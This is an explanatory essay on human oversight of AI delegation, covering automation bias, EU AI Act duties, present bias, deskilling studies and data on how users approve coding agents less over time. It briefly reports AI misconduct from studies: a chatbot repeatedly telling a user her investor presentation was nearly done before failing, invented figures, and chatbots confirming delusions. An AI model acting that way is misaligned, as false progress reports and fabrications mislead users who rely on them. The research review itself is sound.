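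Managers can also change who does the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, choosing reviewers who know the subject, and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, and a second look whenever one person approves a long series of changes. These proposals fit the evidence on divided attention and repeated prompts, but they need testing with AI agents.

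### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and lending. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

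These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which would last until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and lending.

Knowing about automation bias probably helps with only part of the problem. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because a warned person can question an instruction in front of her but has nothing to question when the machine gives no alert. A loan clerk who knows about automation bias may look harder at the applications the system recommends and still miss the forged payslip it didn't flag.

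For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by face, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, but they worked as a crew, so each person could rely on the other to watch for errors. Separate checks might do better, especially if neither person knows what the other decided. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require organisations to test overseers with planted errors.

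## Present bias, defaults and loss of skill

An overseer can catch only the errors she still knows how to recognise. If the gardener hasn't prepared a tax return for three years, she may no longer notice that the AI has entered her van in the wrong category. She would also need longer to prepare a return herself, so delegating the next one looks better than it used to. The delegation rule doesn't account for this effect because it treats every decision separately. Delegating once can also make the next delegation more likely because people give extra weight to effort they can avoid today and tend to leave settings as they are.

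### Effort today, skill later

Economists usually describe present bias with the quasi-hyperbolic model, which David Laibson applied to saving in 1997 and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin applied to procrastination in 1999. If a person gets *u*<sub>0</sub> today, *u*<sub>1</sub> in the next period, *u*<sub>2</sub> in the one after and so on, she values the whole series at

*u*<sub>0</sub> + β(δ*u*<sub>1</sub> + δ<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>2</sub> + δ<sup>3</sup>*u*<sub>3</sub> + …)

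The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion for each additional period of waiting. The factor β reduces the value of anything that doesn't happen today. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

Suppose the gardener's AI gets 15% of returns wrong. She then expects to lose £6 to errors whether she prepares a return herself or checks one the AI prepared. Her effort costs £10 if she prepares it and £4 if she checks it, so delegating saves her £6 today. But suppose also that each return she doesn't prepare makes her slightly worse at spotting the AI's errors, which costs her 50p on each of the next 16 returns, or £8 in total. To keep the sums simple, let δ be 1.

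Without present bias she would prepare the return, since £8 is more than £6. If her β is 0.7, the later loss feels like only £5.60, so she delegates.

She plans to prepare the next return herself. The saving from delegating it and the loss that would follow both lie in the future, so today they feel like £4.20 and £5.60. When the return falls due, the saving is immediate, and she delegates again. After 20 quarters she has saved £120 of effort at an eventual cost of £160.

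O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to keep such resolutions, from sophisticated people, who know that they won't. Knowing this would not change the gardener's choice today, but it would give her a reason to limit her later choices. She would pay up to £1.40 now to lock herself out of the AI for next quarter's return. For the same reason, Laibson was interested in savings that are hard to withdraw.

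A β of 0.7 is probably too low for most people. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had people divide tedious computer tasks between different dates, and estimated β at about 0.89. Present bias of that size affects only decisions that are already close. The gardener, for example, would delegate against her own long-run interest only if the later loss were between £6 and about £6.74.

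Present bias can also delay delegation. Suppose that connecting the AI to her accounts would take £30 worth of effort and then save her £6 a quarter. With a β of 0.7, putting the job off until next quarter makes the effort feel £9 smaller today, and she gives up only £6 by waiting. If she is naive, she will make the same calculation every quarter and never connect it, although the savings would make up for the effort in little more than a year. So present bias tends to delay the first delegation, which takes some setting up, and to encourage later ones, which take none. If a company does the setting up for its customers, present bias no longer delays the first delegation but still encourages later ones.

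### What happens if nobody acts

Once the pension employee gives an agent access to her account, the agent can move her savings even if she does nothing, whereas before they would have stayed in the same fund. Delegation is now the default, and she has to make an effort to take the decision back.

Defaults can have large effects on pensions. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on an American company that had started to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Many also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, which few people had chosen before.

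In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants in total. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of this size would raise the share to about three quarters. The results varied a lot, and a few defaults had no effect or backfired. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users would probably see an AI agent that has been running for a year as both.

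Researchers have since argued about how far to trust such averages. In early 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges. A nudge, such as a default, changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, but the researchers saw signs of publication bias, which makes the average too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04.

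That result casts less doubt on defaults than on other nudges. The corrected data gave evidence against an average effect of nudges that only provide information or reminders, but were inconclusive about those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. It would be unwise either to rely on the figure of 0.68 or to conclude that defaults do nothing.

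The effects of defaults may also shrink with time. In 2024 James Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed nine American pension plans and took account of people who left their jobs and withdrew their savings. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income.

None of this research tested whether people leave an AI in charge because it is the default. The comparison is reasonable for settings such as automatic approval in coding agents, where keeping the default takes no effort and the user may never think about it again. It is weaker where the AI's mistakes annoy people into changing the setting. A default can also limit delegation, for example if a pension agent's access to the account expires every year unless the employee renews it.

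### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi model what happens when reliance and skill affect each other over many similar tasks. A learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Her delegation level, *p*, is the share of tasks she gives to the AI. The AI has its own fixed skill, θ<sub>a</sub>. Two equations describe how fast skill and delegation change:

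dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)<sup>2</sup> − (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)<sup>2</sup>]

In the first equation, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice. The learner improves faster when she does more of the tasks herself and has more left to learn. The term Δ*p*θ represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and the skill she has to lose. The constant Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning.

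In the second equation, delegation rises while the AI's expected loss on a task is lower than the learner's, and falls once hers is lower. Expected loss is (1 − θ)<sup>2</sup>, where θ is skill, so a person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The constant κ sets how quickly the learner adjusts her delegation. The factors in front of the square brackets only keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

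If *p* never changed, skill would always settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), wherever the learner started. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated 30% of her tasks would lose some skill, but it would level off at about 0.54.

When delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the learner reaches full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero, or more generally to whatever level a person has without practice. Between them lies a saddle, a point where skill and delegation would both stay as they are but from which almost any disturbance leads to one outcome or the other. A ball balanced on a mountain pass is in the same position. The saddle is at

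θ = θ<sub>a</sub>,  *p* = (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)/(1 − θ<sub>a</sub> + Δθ<sub>a</sub>)

With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ at 2, this gives θ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A boundary through the saddle divides all possible starting points. People whose initial delegation is above the boundary for their skill level lose that skill, and people who start below it keep it. The boundary rises with skill, so an expert can delegate much more than a beginner without losing skill.

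Small initial differences can therefore have large consequences. The table shows the outcomes of the equations for people who all start with a skill of 0.4, with Δ at 2 and κ at 3, the values Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations.

| AI's skill | Share of tasks delegated at first | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.5 | 30% | No skill, full delegation |
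| 0.9 | 20% | No skill, full delegation |
| 0.9 | 5% | No skill, full delegation |

With the weaker AI, both learners improve at first. The one who delegates 20% overtakes the AI, so she delegates less and less. The one who delegates 30% reaches a skill of about 0.43, then gets too little practice to improve further. She never overtakes the AI, so she has no reason to delegate less.

### Why better AI makes the trap wider

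If the AI's skill rises to 0.9, the saddle moves to θ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. Delegation now keeps growing until the learner's own skill passes 0.9. Reaching that level takes much more practice, and she has less time for it because the AI's larger lead makes her delegation grow faster. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, for any given starting skill, better AI never raises the maximum amount a learner can delegate at the start and still keep her skill. It usually lowers that limit, so more starting points end in low skill.

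The learner in this model has no bias. She sees accurately how well she and the AI perform, and relies on the AI more only when it is better. The trap would be wider if she overestimated the AI and narrower if she underestimated it, but even people who followed the evidence carefully would fall into it if they looked only at current results.

She doesn't plan ahead, though, and a person who did might practise more. Huang and Vishnoi represent planning ahead by adding a penalty to every delegated task for the skill it erodes. For an AI with a skill of 0.9, a penalty of 0.24 raises its apparent loss from 0.01 to 0.25, which makes it only as tempting as an AI with a skill of 0.5 would be without the penalty. Present bias would make people give this penalty less weight, so it could worsen the trap, which exists even without present bias.

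The low-skill outcome is bad in the model because the model assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and beats every AI. Someone who uses the AI therefore performs better at first but eventually does worse than she would have without it. With an AI skill of 0.5, a person who has come to delegate everything has a loss of 0.25 per task, when practice would have brought it to zero. With an AI skill of 0.9, her loss is only 0.01. Better AI therefore makes the low-skill outcome more likely but much less harmful, at least while the AI keeps working. For tasks where no amount of practice would let a person match the AI, delegating everything would give the best results from the start.

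The model also assumes at first that people learn nothing from work they delegate. If they learn from reading the AI's output, they keep some skill even when they delegate everything. For example, if the AI's skill is 0.9 and learning is half as strong as forgetting, they would keep a skill of 0.3.

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data about people, and present it as a description of possible patterns, not as a forecast. Nobody knows what Δ or κ would be for tax returns or X-rays. To estimate them, researchers would need to follow people over time and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Results from tasks that people choose to do alone would be misleading, since people may choose the ones they find easiest.

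### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

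The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. But the researchers could not randomly assign them to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors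 spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, also less than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a busier clinic or a different mix of patients, since either would lower detection both with and without AI.

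*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections that other doctors have published. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas may be easier to see, and if so, a small loss of skill would not affect how many doctors find.

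Even a real fall in detection would not prove that the doctors had lost skill. They may have looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to having it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. The difference matters because a doctor who has stopped concentrating could start again immediately, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or general trends. It proposes introducing a tool to different teams in a random order, then testing all of them without it.

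A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed results from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before, performance without AI improved over time, and among the rest it stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either, and it covered only one hospital. But if a few months of using AI usually lowered experienced doctors' detection rate by a fifth, some decline should have appeared over three years.

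### Skills that people never learn

Losing a skill and never learning it can look the same from outside. A senior doctor who misses an adenoma she would once have found has lost skill. A trainee who misses the same adenoma may have improved since last year, but less than she would have with more practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers both cases by defining deskilling as people making worse decisions once the algorithm is gone than they would have made if they had never had it. Researchers can therefore detect lost skill by comparing people with their earlier selves, provided nothing else has changed, but to detect missed learning they need to compare them with similar people who worked without AI.

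Such comparisons are easier to arrange, and the evidence is stronger. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school, and they published the results in 2025. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* explains that a third group had a version designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers.

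KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The hints prevented the harm but did not help pupils learn more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success, and the learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model, who judges by current results, would have delegated more.

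Adults at work can miss out on learning in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. A programmer needs this skill to check an AI's work, so using AI while learning may lower *d*,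 the chance of catching an error, before she starts supervising anything.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
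| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. The two programmers who asked questions about finished code may have been unusually curious and might have done well anyway. Still, the table is a reason not to treat all delegation alike, because those two let the AI write the code, as the first group did, and then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked.

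The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show whether the difference would last, or whether people would catch up the next time they used the library. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn. In an early pilot, about a third of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did when the researchers gave stricter instructions.

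Newer experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on maths problems and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up sooner. The paper warns against assuming that these findings hold for every kind of task. Giving up sooner could also affect later tasks, since it makes a person more likely to use AI again.

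*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which some people could ask for AI help more cheaply than others. Cheaper help led people to use the AI more. People who asked for help did worse after losing it, but this is weaker evidence because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask and may have done worse anyway. People who thought more independently while the AI was available did better, which fits the programmers' results.

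All of these experiments tested people soon after they had used AI. De Jong notes that most research on decisions made with AI covers a single session, and that even the longer studies have mainly tracked trust and reliance rather than people's ability to reason alone. Records from AI products can't measure what people could have done without AI, since they only show what people produced with it. For this reason Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

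People early in their careers may be more exposed to loss of skill. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. The early-career doctors tended to rely on it more and often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career mostly searched for themselves and used the AI to check for anything they had missed, while most of the late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and switched it off. Thirteen interviews are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, the people who delegate most are those who still have most to learn, and today's experts will look unaffected for years after the supply of new ones has begun to shrink.

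### When does losing a skill matter?

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few drivers today could cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, yet most drivers reach their destination sooner than they used to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the worrying studies of AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that supports the opposite conclusion. Losing a skill matters little to someone who no longer needs it, and keeping it up takes time she could use for something else.

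The loss of skill matters more if the AI may be unavailable. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before she gets an AI, in 32% when she works with it, and in only 22% when she later works without it. Her patients do better overall than before she got the AI as long as it is available for more than 60% of examinations. If it is unavailable for one examination in ten, she finds adenomas in 31% of patients on average, so the benefit of the AI outweighs the loss of her unaided skill.

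It is uncertain how much AI improves adenoma detection. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI increased detection for both strong and weak doctors in more than 334,000 American colonoscopies, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit. If the tool didn't help, a doctor who lost skill by using it would have had no benefit to offset the loss.

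An average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. If one doctor's system breaks down, a colleague can take her patients, but if every hospital uses the same system and it fails after an update, all the doctors will be working below their old standard on the same day. Keeping the skill is then a form of insurance, and its value depends on how bad the worst day would be. Airlines have pilots practise manual flying for this reason, even though the autopilot handles most of an ordinary flight.

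Skill also matters if people need it to check the machine. The programmers who had learned least about Trio were worst at finding errors in code, so they would have been poor supervisors of an AI that wrote it. A person could lose the ability to do the work but keep the ability to check it, much as a restaurant critic can judge a dish she couldn't cook. For some tasks that may be enough. A company could test whether its staff can still check the work by planting errors for them to catch, and could give some of them regular practice without AI to see whether they catch more.

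Someone who has lost a skill can often relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it, but a person who never had it needs a teacher. A gardener who forgets how to prepare a tax return can hire an accountant or ask a friend, but only if other people have kept the skill. Delegating may be sensible for her and still leave slightly fewer people who can teach the next gardener or notice when the software is wrong. She has no reason to consider this effect on others, and neither the delegation rule nor the £8 in her calculation includes it.

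## How delegation grows in actual use

If delegating one task makes people more likely to delegate the next, they should hand over more the longer they use AI. Some of the most detailed records of everyday use come from coding agents.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The agent asked for approval by default, so people had to change its settings to let it run this way.

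More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user approves each command before it runs, so she rarely needs to stop the agent midway. An experienced user lets it run and steps in when something goes wrong. Letting the agent run could well be better supervision, because people easily get used to routine prompts. Stepping in late is also usually good enough, since only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

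But the rise in interruptions per turn is weak evidence of better supervision. Experienced users may give the agent more to do in each turn. If a new user's turn contained five actions and an experienced user's contained twelve, interruptions would have fallen from one per 100 actions to one per 133. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The records don't show what share of the agent's errors users caught, which is the figure required to apply the delegation rule.

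### Users who stay and users who leave

The rise in automatic approval may not mean that anyone changed their habits. Suppose 100 people start using the agent. From the first day, 20 of them approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. The 20 like the agent and keep using it, but 50 of the 80 stop. Automatic approvers are now 20 of the 50 remaining users, so their share has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone behaving differently.

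People who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so these people must have averaged about five sessions a day or more. Comparing their first 50 sessions with their latest 50 would show whether they had changed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People who seemed to know the subject well handed over more work at a time. An instruction from an expert led to about twelve actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value and other differences, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was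 associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

If people delegated mainly because they didn't know enough to do or judge the work, novices should have delegated the most. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. But the expertise ratings came from an AI model that used the same transcripts, and they depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. A user whose session went smoothly may therefore have looked more expert than she was.

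### Personal decisions

People can't test a decision to leave a partner in advance the way programmers can test code by running it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It counted a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own or their actions went against their values. This is a much smaller loss than the lasting loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

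A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers used AI models to filter the conversations and rate how likely each was to have such an effect, on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study.

| What was at risk | What counted as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
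| The user's own value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The last row is closest to delegation. Its moderate form, in which someone regularly hands over significant but separate decisions, was far more common than the severe form, at about 1 in 113 conversations. The rate of severe cases is uncertain because the AI may have rated some moderate conversations as severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level, but rating just 2% of the moderate conversations one level too high would be enough to account for all the severe cases of this kind.

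Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software. Typically, users asked the chatbot what to do or write and accepted the answer with little objection. Some sent an AI-written message to a partner or relative and then told the chatbot they regretted it. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

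Asking an AI for help with a difficult message isn't a mistake in itself, since someone who writes badly when angry may express herself better with its wording. Sharma and colleagues did not know what most users went on to do, or how things would have turned out without the AI.

### A rising trend in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase.

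But the mix of conversations people rate can change. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 40 are complaints about basic failures and three are potentially disempowering. If a better model reduces the complaints to ten, the same three conversations make up 4.3% of the total, up from 3%. The people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more comfortable discussing their problems with an AI. The sharpest rise came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it took several months, so the releases alone probably don't explain it. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether any one person was handing over more decisions.

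Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. That makes sense, because people notice when a message they sent backfires but can't regret a false belief while they still hold it. Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

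### The same people over five days

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed the same 992 people, though only for five days. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with an AI about a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on each person's survey answers for another, and no personal information for a control group.

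In all three groups, people became more willing to accept and act on the AI's advice, by about a third of a standard deviation between the first day and the last. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. These results cover only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise can't be due to people dropping out, as it could be in the Claude Code figures. Better technology probably doesn't explain it either, because willingness also rose in the control group, whose AI remembered nothing from one day to the next.

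So repeated use seemed to make people more receptive. They may have been just as careful as before, since five useful conversations are a reason to take the sixth more seriously. The daily topics also changed, and good advice may have been easier to get on some of the later ones.

After the last session, participants had to find new uses for a household item, and the AI offered some impossible suggestions. People who had used a personalised AI accepted about as many of these as the control group did. Everyone did this task only once, so it can't show whether five days of use made people worse at rejecting bad suggestions.

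### Keeping an unreliable assistant

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why people keep using a tool that makes mistakes. It draws on interviews conducted in 2025 with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The main participants all used a chatbot daily. Many said AI had made them more capable, and this mattered more to them than its errors.

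A business owner called Rhonda (the names are pseudonyms) asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she believed it had helped her in more important ways, including getting out of a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure and laughed it off, saying "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

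These people don't fit the usual picture of someone who trusts AI too much, and Beacock and colleagues reject "overtrust" as an explanation. In their view, people weigh what they gain against the harm an error might do, much as the delegation rule suggests. However, Sal knew the chatbot was unreliable and still noticed the invented figure only after a long conversation.

The gains may also be smaller than they seem. Charmaine, an office worker in Singapore, credited AI with her higher pay and her colleagues' respect, but she might have earned both without it. Some participants worried about the long-term effects. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

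The study also suggests that people don't always delegate in small steps. Participants often described an early surge of enthusiasm and use, and later errors did little to put them off. Those whose lives were least stable tended to use AI for the widest range of problems. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, asked it about grief, diet and trouble at work. A person in her position may delegate more because she has fewer people to ask.

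These findings seem to conflict with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. But the findings come from people who were still using AI every day when they were recruited. Anyone who had given up on AI after a bad mistake would not have been in the study, so it can't show how common that reaction is.

### What people say they would hand over

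In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, only 15% of answers asked for the AI to do the entire task, and 16% asked for it to do none. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), people wanted the most automation for travel (2.4) and communication (nearly the same), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.5). People were divided on personal finance, with 17% of answers giving the AI the whole task and 19% giving it none.

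People in the survey were reluctant to hand over emotional matters, yet Sharma and colleagues found conversations about relationships in the chat records. These findings may not conflict, because the two sources cover different people and most of the conversations about relationships showed little sign of a problem. But someone may also say in a survey that she would make such decisions herself, then ask a chatbot what to text her partner after an argument. In earlier experiments, people used AI more often than they had predicted.

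### Explanations other than bias

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* found that after ChatGPT's release, the time American college students spent on maths word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters, compared with problems that use interactive graphs. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, so a general loss of interest in maths is an unlikely cause. But better chatbots, more students learning about them from friends, and individual students coming to depend on them could all have produced this gradual fall.

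Better models probably explain part of the growth in delegation to coding agents. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of the growth, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly over several months and did not jump with each release. That argument is not very strong, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

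An AI system can also become more useful to a particular person without a new model. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps organise seminars and turns users' corrections into rules for next time. Ten people tried it over two days and came to rely on it more, with good reason, because it had learned how they liked to write emails and chase replies. They still wanted control when something unexpected came up.

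Learning to use a tool can also lead people to rely on it more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer service staff used an AI assistant's suggestions more over time. The paper links this to growing familiarity, which may have improved the staff's judgement or, as with the code reviewers, made them check less carefully.

The kind of work people give AI also affects how much they delegate. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while people used the agent more for running software, analysing data and writing documents. Some of these jobs may need less supervision or involve too many steps to approve one at a time.

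Anthropic also changed the product by making automatic approval the default for several of Claude Code's paid plans on 14 August 2026, according to Mboizi (2026) in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*. Any later rise in automatic approval on those plans partly reflects the company's decision.

Busy people may also delegate more because they have less time to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that some practitioners skipped reviews when they were in a hurry, and that 25.2% of those surveyed said their attention to what agents were doing was limited or had declined. If workload is the cause, people should resume checking when they are less busy, whereas those who have become habituated may not.

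Kulveit and colleagues describe competition as one of the main causes. Anthropic says that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. These customers may have been more productive anyway, but a rival that sees the figure will feel pressure to use it too. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the results reflect human values less well. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted less automation at work than in travel or communication. If delegation still grows fastest at work, employers are a more likely cause than employees' own wishes.

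There is less evidence on whether people copy their colleagues' use of AI. Dagmar, a German lawyer interviewed by Beacock and colleagues, feared that using AI would make her look lazy. She would presumably worry less if her colleagues used it openly. Copying them could be sensible, since their experience is some evidence of the AI's error rate. It becomes risky when they are copying one another and none of them has checked how often the AI is wrong.

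### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so researchers could tell many of them apart with the right records and experiments.

| Explanation | What should happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Delegation grows after new releases and levels off without them | Keep a random group of users on the old model |
| Product changes | Delegation changes when the default does | Give new users different defaults at random |
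| Workload | Checking falls in busy weeks and recovers afterwards | Compare review records with deadlines and staffing |
| Competition | Delegation rises after rivals adopt AI, even if staff are reluctant | Combine company records with staff surveys |
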